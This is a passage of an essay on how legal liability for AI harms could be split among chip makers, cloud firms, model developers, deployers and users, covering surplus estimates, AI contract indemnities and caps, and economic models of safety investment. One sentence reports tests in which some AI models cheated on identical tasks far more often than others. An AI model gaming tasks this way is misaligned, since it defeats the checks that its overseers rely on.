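Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated users' gains from generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They offered American adults a choice between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for money. The average user wanted about $98 to give it up. Multiplying that by 12 months and about 82 million users gives a surplus of roughly $97bn for 2024. By their count, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in about $7bn from generative AI that year.

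The estimate is rough because people often ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a few enthusiasts can raise the average. The experiment measured the loss of all generative AI, but someone who lost only one chatbot could switch to another, so the surplus from a single product is usually much smaller. The figure covers 2024, so it is out of date, and it leaves out what businesses gained.

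Even so, it creates a problem for anyone who wants to assign liability in proportion to gains. If users gained $97bn and the four companies' entire $7bn of revenue counted as gain, the companies would owe less than 7% of the compensation and users would owe the rest. Supporters of the profit principle usually want large companies to pay more than that. They could leave users out of the calculation, but then liability would be based on commercial profit rather than benefit in general.

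### Nordhaus's estimate

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, suggests that this pattern is normal for new technology. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity growth in American industries with how much of the gain stayed in profits, beyond an ordinary return on investment. Most of the gain reached buyers as lower prices. If innovators had kept most of it, profits would have risen along with productivity.

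Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the benefit when an innovation was new, and that their extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. After ten years, they would keep less than 1% of the yearly benefit, and buyers would get the rest. The innovators' share averages 2.2% over the life of an innovation, with later years counting for less.

The 2.2% estimate is a reason to expect competition to erode much of AI companies' current profit, and Anthropic's price cuts are consistent with that. But it is an average across the economy over half a century, so it doesn't measure what one company earns from one product. Dividing Nvidia's quarterly operating profit by 2.2% would imply $3.5 trillion of social value in three months, more than a third of US output over the same period. Nvidia probably keeps a far larger share of the value it creates than the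 average innovator did, at least for now.

Nordhaus also didn't separate buyers' gains from the gains of people who neither buy nor sell. The gains of this second group matter for deciding whether the public should pay part of the cost.

### How competition and regulation move the gains

Qian and colleagues used their model of one developer and two competing firms to study quality competition, price competition, subsidies and cheaper computing.

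The developer first sets a fee for fine-tuning and another for each use of the finished model. The firms then decide how much data to use. More data makes the product better, but each extra batch costs more to clean and process than the last. Finally, the firms set their prices and customers choose between them. A firm's profit is:

(price − usage fee) × sales − fine-tuning fee × data − cost of preparing the data

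The developer earns fees and pays for the computing that fine-tuning requires. The table shows who gains and loses when policy or costs change.

| Change | Consumers | Developer | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competition on quality | Gain | Gains | Lose |
| More competition on price | Gain only if computing or data preparation is expensive | Gains, unless competition on quality is already strong | Sometimes gain |
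| Government subsidy for computing | Gain | Gains | Gain, unless computing is very expensive |
| Cheaper computing | Gain | Gains | Gain, unless computing is very expensive |

Surprisingly, a rule that makes prices easier to compare can leave consumers worse off. The firms will cut their prices and earn less on each sale, so they have less reason to pay for fine-tuning, and quality may fall. The developer lowers its fine-tuning fee to win back business, which helps quality, but not enough to prevent the harm to consumers when computing and data preparation are cheap.

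A subsidy always helps consumers, but it may cost the government more than consumers gain. Qian and colleagues find that the subsidy is worth the money only when computing and data preparation are fairly cheap and the subsidy isn't too large.

Their equations also show how much the shares might move. Suppose the cost coefficients are 1 for computing and 3 for data preparation, and the strength of price competition is 1. If the strength of quality competition rises from 1 to 3, the two firms' combined share of the gains falls from about 19% to 14%. Consumers' share rises from 22% to 25%, and the developer's from just under 60% to 61%. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how a consumer-protection rule about advertising could reduce what the firms owe an injured person.

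The model probably exaggerates the developer's share because it has only one developer, while real firms could threaten to move to a rival. It also has no separate chip maker or cloud company, though such companies earn most of the published profit.

### Charging the companies in the table

Suppose a product that runs on Anthropic's model, Amazon's cloud and Nvidia's chips causes $100m of harm. If we leave out the deployer and the users and divide the bill using the third-quarter figures, the three companies would pay the following shares.

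| Measure | Nvidia | Amazon Web Services | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | $81.3m | $18.7m | $0 |
| Revenue | $64.8m | $25.7m | $9.5m |

On either measure, most of the bill goes to Nvidia, which had no say in the product's design. Nvidia can't teach the model to check a dose, and its chips could also be used to forecast the weather. Keating's fairness argument doesn't clearly support charging Nvidia either, since he would make an enterprise pay for the characteristic risks of its own activity. Nvidia would raise its prices to cover the cost, so weather forecasters would help pay for wrong doses. The company that trained the model would pay nothing under the first measure.

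The obvious fix is to count only what each company earns from the product that caused the harm. This would remove most of Nvidia's and Amazon's profits from the calculation. It would also stop a developer's total earnings from determining how much it pays for harm caused by a small customer's product. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, and according to Sacra, no single customer provided more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

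However, profit from a single product is hard to establish because a developer trains one model for thousands of products. If training costs $1bn, an accountant could divide that cost among customers equally, by usage or by revenue, and each method would produce a different profit for the same product. The developer would prefer the method that showed a loss on the harmful product.

Revenue from the product is easier to find because it appears on invoices, but companies record similar sales differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer spends $1 on a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share, about 20 cents. A rule based on reported revenue would charge Anthropic five times as much for the same sale.

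Subtracting what each company pays to others in the chain would remove this difference. Suppose the clinics in the earlier example pay the software firm $10m a year for the prescription assistant. The firm pays the developer $6m, and the developer pays $3m for computing. After their other costs, the firm makes a profit of $3m and the developer makes $1m. The shares below are for those two companies only.

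| Measure | Developer's share | Software firm's share |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the product | 25% | 75% |
| Revenue from the product | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Revenue from the product, less payments to others in the chain | 43% | 57% |
| Revenue of the whole company, if the developer is the size of Anthropic | Over 99% | Under 1% |

The choice of profit measure affects safety as well as fairness. The developer's safety training costs $0.6m and prevents $2m of harm, so the developer will pay for it only if it bears more than 30% of that harm. Of the measures compared, only profit from the product would lead the developer to skip the training.

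Of these measures, revenue less payments to others seems the most practical. A court could work it out from contracts and invoices without deciding how to divide the cost of training a model, and a developer that was losing money overall would still have to pay. The measure works badly when a product has no price of its own. Google's AI app has a billion users, and Alphabet says its AI investments are also increasing the number of searches. Some of the gain therefore ends up in Google's $63bn of quarterly search revenue, where nobody can separate it from the rest. A developer may also give its model away, hoping to sell something else later.

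Under this measure, chip and computing suppliers would also still pay unless the law first excluded companies with no control over the product. The clinics would pay nothing, although their $6m surplus is the largest gain in the example.

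## What AI contracts say about who pays

Companies have often already divided the cost of harm by contract, usually without regard to who earns what, before any court tries to divide it by revenue. Consumers generally agree to cover the provider's losses. Businesses that pay for a model get protection against copyright claims but bear most of the cost if a wrong answer injures someone.

### What consumers agree to

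The broadest evidence on consumer terms comes from Newman and Sawicki, law professors at Memphis and Miami. In late 2024 they compiled 101 generative AI products from two lists: the 50 most visited websites, according to the venture capital firm a16z, and the products that one law firm's clients most wanted to follow. One product shut down, and they dropped 14 others, including cloud services and four business products whose makers rely heavily on private contracts. Their research assistants downloaded the terms of the remaining 86 between January and May 2025. At least two assistants coded each set of terms, and the professors settled any differences.

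In 75 of the 86 contracts, the user has to indemnify the provider. If a publisher or anyone else sues the provider over something the clause covers, the provider can make the user pay. Most clauses list several circumstances that trigger this obligation.

| What can trigger the user's duty to pay | Share of the 75 clauses |
|---|---|
| Breaking the terms | 85.3% |
| Using the service generally | 80.0% |
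| Content that the user supplies | 74.7% |
| Output that the AI generates | 13.3% |

The low figure for output may understate users' liability, because a clause that covers any use of the service probably covers its output too. Nearly four-fifths of the clauses also make the user pay the provider's lawyers.

Users can break the terms without knowing it. In 36 of the 86 sets of terms, the user promises not to infringe anyone's copyright or similar rights. Someone who asks for a picture of a detective can't tell whether the result closely resembles a drawing in the training data. If it does, they may have broken their promise. Only two providers, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, agree to indemnify users against copyright claims over output, and only in certain circumstances.

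Other clauses limit what users can recover when the provider is at fault.

| Clause | Share of the 86 tools |
|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 97.7% |
| Rules out some kinds of damages, such as indirect losses | 96.5% |
| Lets one side change the terms without the other's consent | 96.5% |
| Excludes negligence claims | 84.9% |
| Fixes or caps damages | 83.7% |
| Requires arbitration | 54.7% |
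| Bars class actions | 51.2% |

The caps on liability are low. Seven providers set a fixed sum, between $50 and $500. Another 24 cap it at what the user has paid them, which is nothing for a free service. Most of the rest combine the two methods. Adobe's limit, for example, is $100 or the last three months' fees, whichever is greater. Under a limit like that, a person who lost $5,000 because of a false answer from a free tool could win their case and collect only $100.

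In some respects, AI providers treat users better than other online companies do. An earlier survey found arbitration clauses in 66% of online contracts, compared with 55% of the AI contracts. Of the 47 AI providers that require arbitration, 31 still let users go to small-claims court.

These figures don't measure how often providers do what their contracts allow. Customers would soon leave a company that sent them large legal bills, so many providers may never use the indemnity. Newman and Sawicki reply that the American recording industry sued music fans anyway in the 2000s, and one jury awarded $1.92m against a person who had downloaded 24 songs. They add that if copyright suits bankrupted an AI company, the trustee in charge of its remaining assets might have a legal duty to collect from former users. This second reply is more convincing, because a bankrupt company has no customers to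 lose.

### Six chatbots under European law

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined fewer services in more detail, from the position of a consumer in the European Union. They saved the 21 documents that made up the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT on 6 November 2025. Two people answered 59 questions about each service, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them resolve differences.

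All six companies make users solely responsible for both input and output, and liable if a third party complains about either. None of the companies accepts liability for output or explains how users could control it. They also don't promise accurate answers, even to paying users. Users who break the rules can lose their accounts.

Some terms also make it harder to find out what went wrong. Mistral, the French company behind Le Chat, forbids customers from reporting a "serious incident" to the authorities unless AI law requires it. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI have changed some of their documents since the study, but a preliminary check by Pandit and colleagues found that several of the main problems remained.

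### What paying businesses get

Business customers get more protection against copyright claims than consumers do. At the end of 2023, Anthropic joined Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Adobe, IBM and Shutterstock in protecting customers against intellectual property claims over output, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. All of the companies made exceptions, and they generally excluded users of free versions. Microsoft and Google protect many business customers against these claims, but the consumer terms of Copilot and Gemini leave users liable for output.

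Newman and Sawicki think this has misled the public. OpenAI's "Copyright Shield" won favourable headlines, but it covers only enterprise customers and API users. Most people who use ChatGPT have no such protection.

The exceptions can remove much of the protection. The comparison below draws on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

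| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Customers protected over output | API, ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Businesses, for paid use |
| Claims covered | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only, including claims over training data |
| Customer should have known the output infringed | No protection | No protection |
| Customer changed the output or combined it with other products | No protection | No protection to the extent that this caused the claim |
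| Customer disabled or ignored safety features | No protection | No specific exception, but none for claims that arise from a breach of the contract |
| Trademark claims over commercial use | No protection | No protection |
| Cap on the output indemnity | None | None |
| Cap on most other liability | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees |

OpenAI also excludes test versions of its products and a feature that creates synthetic voices. Anthropic excludes claims that someone infringed a patent by using an invention described in the output.

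The exception for combined products could matter most to deployers. Businesses that buy access through an API nearly always put the output into their own products. Read literally, OpenAI's exception would leave many of them with no protection over output, even though OpenAI names API customers among those it protects. A court might avoid this result by applying the exception only where the combination caused the infringement, a limit that Anthropic's wording already includes.

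Neither company's indemnity covers an injury or a financial loss caused by a wrong answer. Anthropic lets customers decide whether a person should review the output, and requires them to warn their own users that factual statements may be false. OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It tells users of its healthcare product to check the information and use their own professional judgment, and it makes users of its financial products responsible for their decisions. Customers who let an AI agent act for them are also responsible for what it does, including what it buys.

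A customer could still sue for breach of contract. OpenAI, for instance, promises businesses that its services will broadly match their documentation, but it expressly doesn't promise accurate output. Both companies also exclude most indirect losses, such as lost profits, and apply the cap to what remains.

The cap links what a developer pays to what it earns, but only as an upper limit. Suppose two software firms use the same model, and a fault in it injures one patient served by each firm. Each patient is owed $1m. One firm pays the developer $6m a year and the other pays $6,000. If both firms have a valid claim against the developer, the first can recover the whole $1m and the second only $6,000, even though the harm and its cause are the same.

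### What changes for a fine-tuner

A fine-tuner adds its own data, which gives the developer a reason to withdraw protection. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract, excluded any infringement claim arising from fine-tuning or customisation by someone other than OpenAI. The newer agreement excludes claims arising from modifying the services. The current terms for output have a narrower exclusion for fine-tuning, under which the customer loses protection if it had no right to use the fine-tuning files that produced the infringing output.

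Under the narrower wording, a legal publisher that fine-tunes a model could keep its protection over output if it used its own articles, but would lose it if it used a competitor's. This division is sensible because the fine-tuner chose the files. Anthropic similarly excludes claims to the extent that they arise from a customer's data or the customer's changes to the service.

Proving where the copied text came from is difficult. If an infringing paragraph appears in both the developer's training data and the fine-tuner's files, each company can blame the other's copy. Running the same request on the original model, as Hacker and Holweg suggest for tracing other faults, would help. A fine-tuner will therefore be in a stronger position if it keeps good records of its data.

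A fine-tuner that downloads a free model has even less protection. It doesn't pay for the developer's service, so an indemnity for paying customers doesn't cover it.

### Following a copyright claim

Suppose a clinic uses AI to write patient leaflets, and the leaflets copy ten of a medical publisher's works. American law allows damages of up to $30,000 per work even if the infringement was innocent. Newman and Sawicki use the same figures to show how a jury could award $300,000.

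If the clinic used a free chatbot, it will probably bear the cost whoever the publisher sues. If the publisher wins against the clinic, the clinic can recover perhaps $100 from the provider. If the publisher instead wins against the provider, the provider can demand $300,000 and its legal costs from the clinic under a typical indemnity.

Now suppose the clinic used a product from a software firm that pays for a developer's API. If the publisher sues the firm, the developer has to defend the case and pay the $300,000 unless an exception applies. If the firm rewrote the leaflets or knew the text was copied, it may have to pay the full amount itself.

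The publisher might instead sue the clinic, which has no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic's promise covers the software firm and its staff but not the firm's customers, so the clinic would have to rely on whatever the firm had promised it. If the firm had promised to cover such claims, it might not be able to pass the cost on to Anthropic, because Anthropic agreed to pay what a third party wins on an infringement claim, not what the firm owes under another contract.

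### Following an injury claim

In the $40m disaster from the clinic example, a fault in the prescription assistant leads to wrong doses for many patients. The software firm pays the developer $6m a year for the model. The patients never signed the developer's terms, so the cap doesn't limit their injury claims, and they can sue the firm, the developer or both.

If they win against the software firm, it owes them $40m and has no indemnity to cover it. The firm could sue the developer for breach of contract or negligence. The developer would answer that it sold the model "as is" and that checking the output was the firm's job. Even if the firm won, it would normally recover no more than $6m, leaving it to bear at least $34m. OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence, so the firm might recover more if OpenAI had known that the model misplaced decimal points in prescriptions and had done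 nothing about it.

If the patients win against the developer, the result depends on which of the two companies' contracts applies. OpenAI's business customers agree to indemnify it against third-party claims related to the applications they build. The cap doesn't apply to this promise, so OpenAI could demand the full $40m from the software firm.

Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to the data they provide or to a breach of its usage rules. The firm would have to pay if the wrong dose came from its own faulty drug list. If the model misread a correct record, Anthropic would probably bear most of the cost, although it could argue that the claim was "related to" the record the firm supplied.

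| Who the patients sue | OpenAI's contract | Anthropic's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Firm bears at least $34m | Firm bears at least $34m |
| Developer, after a fault in the firm's data | Firm bears $40m | Firm bears $40m |
| Developer, after a fault in the model | Firm bears $40m | Developer probably bears at least $34m |

The table assumes that both companies can pay, the courts enforce the contracts and nobody was grossly negligent. Anthropic's cap applies to both sides, so outside the indemnities neither company can recover more than $6m from the other. When the model is at fault, how much each company ends up paying may therefore depend on which one the patients' lawyers sue. That is hard to defend on any theory of who should pay, because the choice of defendant doesn't change either company's profits or its ability to prevent the harm.

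OpenAI's contract is more predictable, but it leaves the firm with nearly all the cost in every case, even though only the developer can train the model to be safer.

### Who controls the output

The usual justification for these terms is that users choose what to do with the product. Under OpenAI's terms for AI agents, the customer decides what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and is responsible for what the agent then does. A developer with thousands of business customers can't review every use, and can reasonably expect a company that sells medical software to know more about prescriptions than the developer does. Newman and Sawicki also accept that it may be unfair to make a provider pay when a user deliberately bypasses its safeguards.

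Pandit and colleagues reply that the user controls only part of what produces an answer. The provider trains the model, adds its own instructions, and runs filters whose rules it doesn't disclose. A user who gets an unlawful answer can only reword the request and hope for a better one. They give the example of the social media company X, which blamed only users when its chatbot Grok produced sexual abuse images of children.

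People who ask for such images are responsible for asking, but X could have made Grok refuse, so both had some control. The providers' argument therefore justifies giving users a share of the responsibility, but the consumer terms give them all of it. In Gray Swan's tests, some models cheated far more often than others on identical tasks, which also suggests that providers have some control over how their models behave.

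The argument is more persuasive when applied to deployers than to consumers. The software firm chose to use the model for prescriptions, and it can hire pharmacists to check the drafts. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem can't check it against every published poem.

### How much bargaining takes place

The argument for letting contracts decide who pays depends on whether people know what they are agreeing to and can bargain over it. Consumer terms meet neither condition. Newman and Sawicki cite research in which only 0.2% of internet users opened the terms. Those who read them learn little about how accurate the product is, and in 47 of the 86 cases the provider can later change the terms without meaningful notice.

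Business contracts come closer to matching liability to profit. By the end of 2023, at least seven large providers offered customers protection against claims over output, which suggests that business customers wanted it and that providers competed to supply it. OpenAI also promises not to materially reduce this protection without the customer's written agreement.

The division of copyright risk makes some economic sense too. The developer knows what data it trained the model on, which a customer can't inspect, while the customer knows whether it edited the output or turned off a filter. Each bears much of the risk it is better placed to control, which is roughly what one would expect from Coase's argument if the two had bargained.

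Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard terms offer an indemnity for injury at any price. The same terms apply to a prescription assistant and an app that writes birthday poems, although their risks are very different. It makes sense for the software firm to pay for mistakes that its pharmacists could have caught, but the firm and the developer could both gain if the firm also paid the developer extra for safety training and an injury indemnity, as in the earlier bargain over the prescription assistant.

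A large customer may negotiate better terms in private. Anthropic allows changes that both sides sign, and Newman and Sawicki left out four business products because their makers rely on private documents. The published terms are therefore weak evidence of what a national hospital chain can obtain, but better evidence of what a start-up with ten employees gets, because the start-up has little power to negotiate. It may also be the company least able to pay for an injury.

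### Clauses that courts may refuse to enforce

According to Newman and Sawicki, American courts generally enforce exclusions of warranties and are increasingly willing to enforce exclusions of negligence claims. Courts also usually uphold limits on liability for indirect losses in contracts between businesses, but the law is less settled for contracts with consumers. The caps and exclusions in the injury example are therefore fairly secure in the United States, at least between the software firm and the developer.

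Several consumer clauses are more doubtful:

- **Indemnities from users.** Some state courts might find it too one-sided to make an ordinary user pay a provider's copyright damages.
- **Exclusions of all liability.** Some providers reject every claim that arises from using their product. These clauses seem to go further than any that earlier studies found, and it is unclear whether courts will enforce them.
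- **Changes without consent.** Most courts accept these clauses, but in 2025 a federal appeals court held that one made an arbitration agreement non-binding.
- **Foreign courts.** Nineteen of the 86 providers send disputes to a place outside the United States, and American courts would probably refuse to enforce this.

European consumers have stronger protection. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms covers terms that, contrary to good faith, cause a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. It also lists terms that may be unfair, including some that limit a consumer's rights when a service performs badly or let the supplier change the service without a valid reason. Pandit and colleagues find possible examples of both in the chatbots' terms. They also consider DeepSeek's terms unfair under the directive for applying only Chinese law wherever the customer lives.

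The directive protects only consumers, so it would not help the software firm. Other statutes restrict some contract terms that exclude liability, and the Colorado law described earlier will void certain indemnities between developers and deployers.

Even an unenforceable clause can save a provider money if users believe it. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor, yet employers kept putting them in contracts, and research has found that they still influence workers. A user who reads that damages are capped at $100 may likewise never call a lawyer. For this reason, Newman and Sawicki suggest that legislators consider fining companies that keep using void terms, especially when they use several together.

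## How each division of liability changes spending on safety

Companies choose their precautions before anyone is injured, when they can only estimate what they would owe under court rulings and contracts. A company that cares only about profit buys a precaution if it expects to save more in damages than the precaution costs, so dividing the damages differently can change how many people get hurt.

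### The clinic example under six rules

In the clinic example, safety training costs $0.6m and prevents $2m of the $4m in expected harm, and pharmacist checks cost $0.3m and prevent $1m. With both, harm and precautions together cost $1.9m, the lowest total of any combination.

The table compares six rules, with amounts in millions of dollars. It assumes that the clinics pay nothing, that both companies can pay what they owe, and that neither pays the other to be more careful.

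| Rule | Developer trains | Firm hires pharmacists | Harm plus precautions | Harm left with patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | No | No | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Split by the firms' profits (25/75) | No | Yes | 3.3 | 0 |
| Software firm pays for everything | No | Yes | 3.3 | 0 |
| Developer pays for everything | Yes | No | 2.6 | 0 |
| Equal split (50/50) | Yes | Yes | 1.9 | 0 |
| Negligence duties on both | Yes | Yes | 1.9 | 1.0 |

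Under the profit split, training would save the developer a quarter of $2m, or $0.5m, which is less than the training costs. The developer therefore skips it and pays patients $0.75m a year. But the firm hires pharmacists, because they cost $0.3m and save it $0.75m. The total cost is $3.3m, the same as when the firm pays for everything. The profit split shifts $0.75m of that cost to the developer without making its model any safer.

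Counting the clinics' gains weakens the incentives further, because it cuts the developer's share of liability to 10% and the firm's to 30%. At 30%, the pharmacists save the firm exactly what they cost. If the firm chose not to pay for them, the total would be $4m, the same as when nobody is liable.

If one company pays for all the harm, the other has no reason to spend on safety. Charging the developer works better than charging the firm that deploys the system only because the developer's training prevents more harm than the firm's checks do.

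Negligence duties lead both companies to take their precautions, because a company that didn't would have to pay for the harm it could have prevented. The usual drawbacks are that patients bear the remaining $1m and the court has to know which precautions were worth taking.

### When a split by profit works

Suppose the two companies' profit shares were reversed, with 75% going to the developer and 25% to the firm, and pharmacist checks cost $0.2m instead of $0.3m. Training saves the developer $1.5m and the checks save the firm $0.25m, so each company pays for its precaution. The total cost is $1.8m, the lowest possible at the new price, and the patients receive full compensation.

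This result is largely luck, because the firm would have skipped the checks at the old price of $0.3m. A company buys a precaution only if its share of the harm is larger than the precaution's cost divided by the harm it prevents. In the original example that fraction is 30% for both companies, so both buy their precautions under any split that leaves each with more than 30% of the harm.

The fraction doesn't depend on profit, so a profit split works well only when the company that can prevent the most harm also earns the most. The split is also unstable. If a rival developer enters the market and forces prices down, the first developer's share of the profits may fall below 30%. The developer would then no longer gain from paying for the safety training, even though the training prevents as much harm as before.

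Under the 25/75 split, the firm could pay the developer to do the training. The developer would lose $0.1m by doing it and the firm would save $1.5m, so a payment of $0.2m would leave both better off. A large deployer might well arrange this if it could check that the training took place. The poor results in the table are therefore most likely for small firms on standard terms.

### Why one sum can't fully motivate two companies

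The equal split works in the example because both precautions are cheap compared with the harm they prevent. If training instead cost $1.2m and the checks cost $0.6m, both would still be worth having, since they would prevent $3m of harm for $1.8m. But each company would act only if it bore more than 60% of the harm, and they can't both bear that much, so no division of the damages would lead to both precautions.

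Economists call this the team problem, after Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When several people share the proceeds of joint work, each bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of what it produces, so each has a reason to free-ride. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* sets out the formal version, in which an employer can observe only the team's total output, so pay can depend only on that total, and the shares must add up to it.

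A company that pays a share *s* of the damages spends on safety until its last dollar prevents 1/*s* dollars of harm. At a 50% share, it stops when its last dollar prevents $2 of harm. The efficient stopping point is where the last dollar prevents $1 of harm, and a company spends that much only if its share is 100%. Two companies can't both have a 100% share if their payments together equal the total harm.

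Most real precautions come in degrees, so the usual result is too little safety instead of none. Suppose the developer can buy its training in four rounds of $0.15m each, which prevent $1m, $0.55m, $0.25m and $0.2m of harm. A developer that paid for all the harm would buy all four, because each prevents more harm than it costs. One with a 50% share would stop after two, and one with a 25% share would stop after the first. Under the 25/75 split, the developer would therefore do some training but leave $1m of harm that it could have prevented for another $0.45m.

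Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider who runs an incentive scheme that doesn't balance the budget. In a liability scheme of this kind, each company would pay for the whole harm, the patients would receive compensation once, and the state would keep the rest. Both companies would then take their precautions. For the last $1m of harm, they would pay $2m in total, and patients would get half of it.

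A rule that makes companies pay twice for every injury might lead them to withdraw a product that does more good than harm. It would also encourage them to keep injuries out of court. If an injury of $10,000 cost the two companies $20,000, they could offer the patient $15,000 to stay quiet, which would leave the companies and the patient better off at the state's expense.

Negligence also avoids the problem, because the court looks at what each company did as well as the total harm, so each company's own carelessness can cost it the full amount. A court could combine the two approaches by charging each company for the harm that its missing precaution would have prevented, then dividing the remaining $1m by profit, with $0.25m for the developer and $0.75m for the firm. Neither training nor pharmacists can reduce that $1m, so how the court divides it doesn't affect whether the companies buy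 them. The division would affect which company had the stronger reason to look for new precautions. The court would also have to tell the different kinds of mistake apart.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the same economics to AI systems with many more parties. If several of them can reduce the harm, a rule under which any one of them bears none of the loss encourages that party to invest too little in prevention. In the paper's example, a human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step faces liability, while the designer of the memory or document search that caused the error does not.

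According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a deployer that faces all the damages from its own product may still do too little checking, because its tools and experience also help other deployers, who don't pay for them. The shortfall grows as the deployer bears less of the harm.

### How a weak rule for deployers can backfire

The analysis so far assumes that the two companies choose their precautions without trying to influence each other. In practice, the developer finishes its model first and can predict how deployers will respond. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when a developer uses this advantage.

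Their simplest model has one developer and one firm that adapts its model. The developer brings the model to a safety level *x*, and the firm then raises the finished product to a level *y*. Customers pay more for safer products, so revenue is *r* × *y*. The developer receives a share *s* of it and the firm receives the rest. Their payoffs are:

Developer: *s* × *r* × *y* − *c*₀ × *x*²

Firm: (1 − *s*) × *r* × *y* − *c*₁ × (*y* − *x*)²

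The last term in each line is the cost of safety. Because of the square, each further improvement costs more than the one before. The parameters *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for each company.

The solution starts with the firm because it moves last. The firm adds safety until a further improvement would cost as much as it earns, which happens at (1 − *s*)*r* / 2*c*₁. That amount doesn't depend on how much safety the developer added, so the developer can expect each unit of its own safety to raise the finished product's safety by one unit, and it invests *sr* / 2*c*₀.

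If *r* = 2, both cost parameters equal 1, and the revenue share is fixed at one half, each company adds 0.5 to the finished product's safety level, bringing it to 1. Each receives 1 in revenue and spends 0.25, for a payoff of 0.75.

Now suppose a regulator requires the firm's finished product to reach a safety level of at least 0.9, which it already exceeds. The developer now knows that the firm must reach 0.9 even if the developer invests nothing. The firm would then have to supply all 0.9 itself, at a cost of 0.81. Its revenue would be 0.9, leaving it with 0.09, so it would stay in the market. The developer would also receive 0.9 and have no costs, which is better than the 0.75 it had before. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

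Without the rule, this trick wouldn't have been worthwhile. The firm would have added only its usual 0.5, and the developer would have received just 0.5.

The same formulas give the results for other safety floors:

| Safety floor | Developer's safety | Finished product's safety | Developer's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 on the firm | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
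| 0.8 on the firm | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 on the firm | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 on the firm | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 1 on the developer, 2 on the firm | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Floors between 0.75 and 1 reduce safety. A floor of 1.2 raises it but leaves the firm with no profit. Floors on both companies work best, doubling safety and leaving each company richer than it would be without regulation. The companies can't achieve this by themselves because of the team problem, in which each pays for its own safety work but receives only half the extra revenue. Each would like to promise more safety work, and the floors make those promises credible. Without them, the firm would have a reason to break its promise once the developer had finished its part.

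Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of model, some weak floor on the firm alone will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. Regulating only the developer never has this effect. The example fixes the revenue share to keep the arithmetic simple, but in the paper's first version the two companies bargain over it after the regulator has announced the floors, and the problem remains. In a later version, Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety, and some floors backfired under each of three standard methods of bargaining.

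The paper is about safety floors, not liability. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East (*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*) that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should choose liability, audits or taxes.

The result applies better to some liability rules than to others. A negligence duty works much like a floor if it falls only on deployers and they meet it once the finished product is safe enough. So does a safe harbour for deployers with a fixed safety test. Strict liability sets no such target, because every further injury adds to the damages owed. Suppose the firm in the example faced damages that fell by 1 for each unit of safety. It would add 1 unit instead of 0.5, whatever the developer did, and the developer would have no reason to cut its own 0.5. If the firm stayed in business, total safety would rise to 1.5.

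### Accuracy and checking

Laufer's model treats safety as a single quantity that both companies can increase. For many AI products, though, the developer decides how accurate to make the system, and the user decides whether to check its answers. De Chiara and colleagues examine how liability affects both decisions.

In their model, a doctor chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one, such as surgery, and can buy an AI system's advice. The system sometimes hallucinates, and then its advice is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can pay to check the advice, which catches some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make hallucinations rarer, but the doctor can't see how much it has spent.

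If the doctor is liable, she pays for both checking and the harm from not checking, so she checks when it is worthwhile. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because the doctor won't pay more for an improvement she can't see, and the developer owes nothing when the system is wrong.

If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy to reduce what it expects to owe, but it invests less than would be ideal because it ignores the benefit to the doctor. The doctor often checks the system's advice too little, but she can also check too much. If she worries about her reputation and knows that someone else will pay, she may be willing to act on a poor system's advice after checking it, whereas a liable doctor would have chosen the safe treatment without checking.

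In a numerical example from De Chiara and colleagues, the risky treatment is worth 4 to the doctor, but three times in ten it would harm the patient by 20 and the doctor's reputation by 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Their formulas give the following results for a system that starts out reliable 40% of the time and for one that starts at 80%. The last column shows the doctor and developer's combined gain after paying for precautions and full damages.

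| Starting reliability | Who is liable | Doctor checks favourable advice | Final reliability | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Doctor | Yes | 40% | 0.81 |
| 40% | Developer | No | 55% | 0.60 |
| 80% | Doctor | Yes | 80% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 89% | 2.19 |

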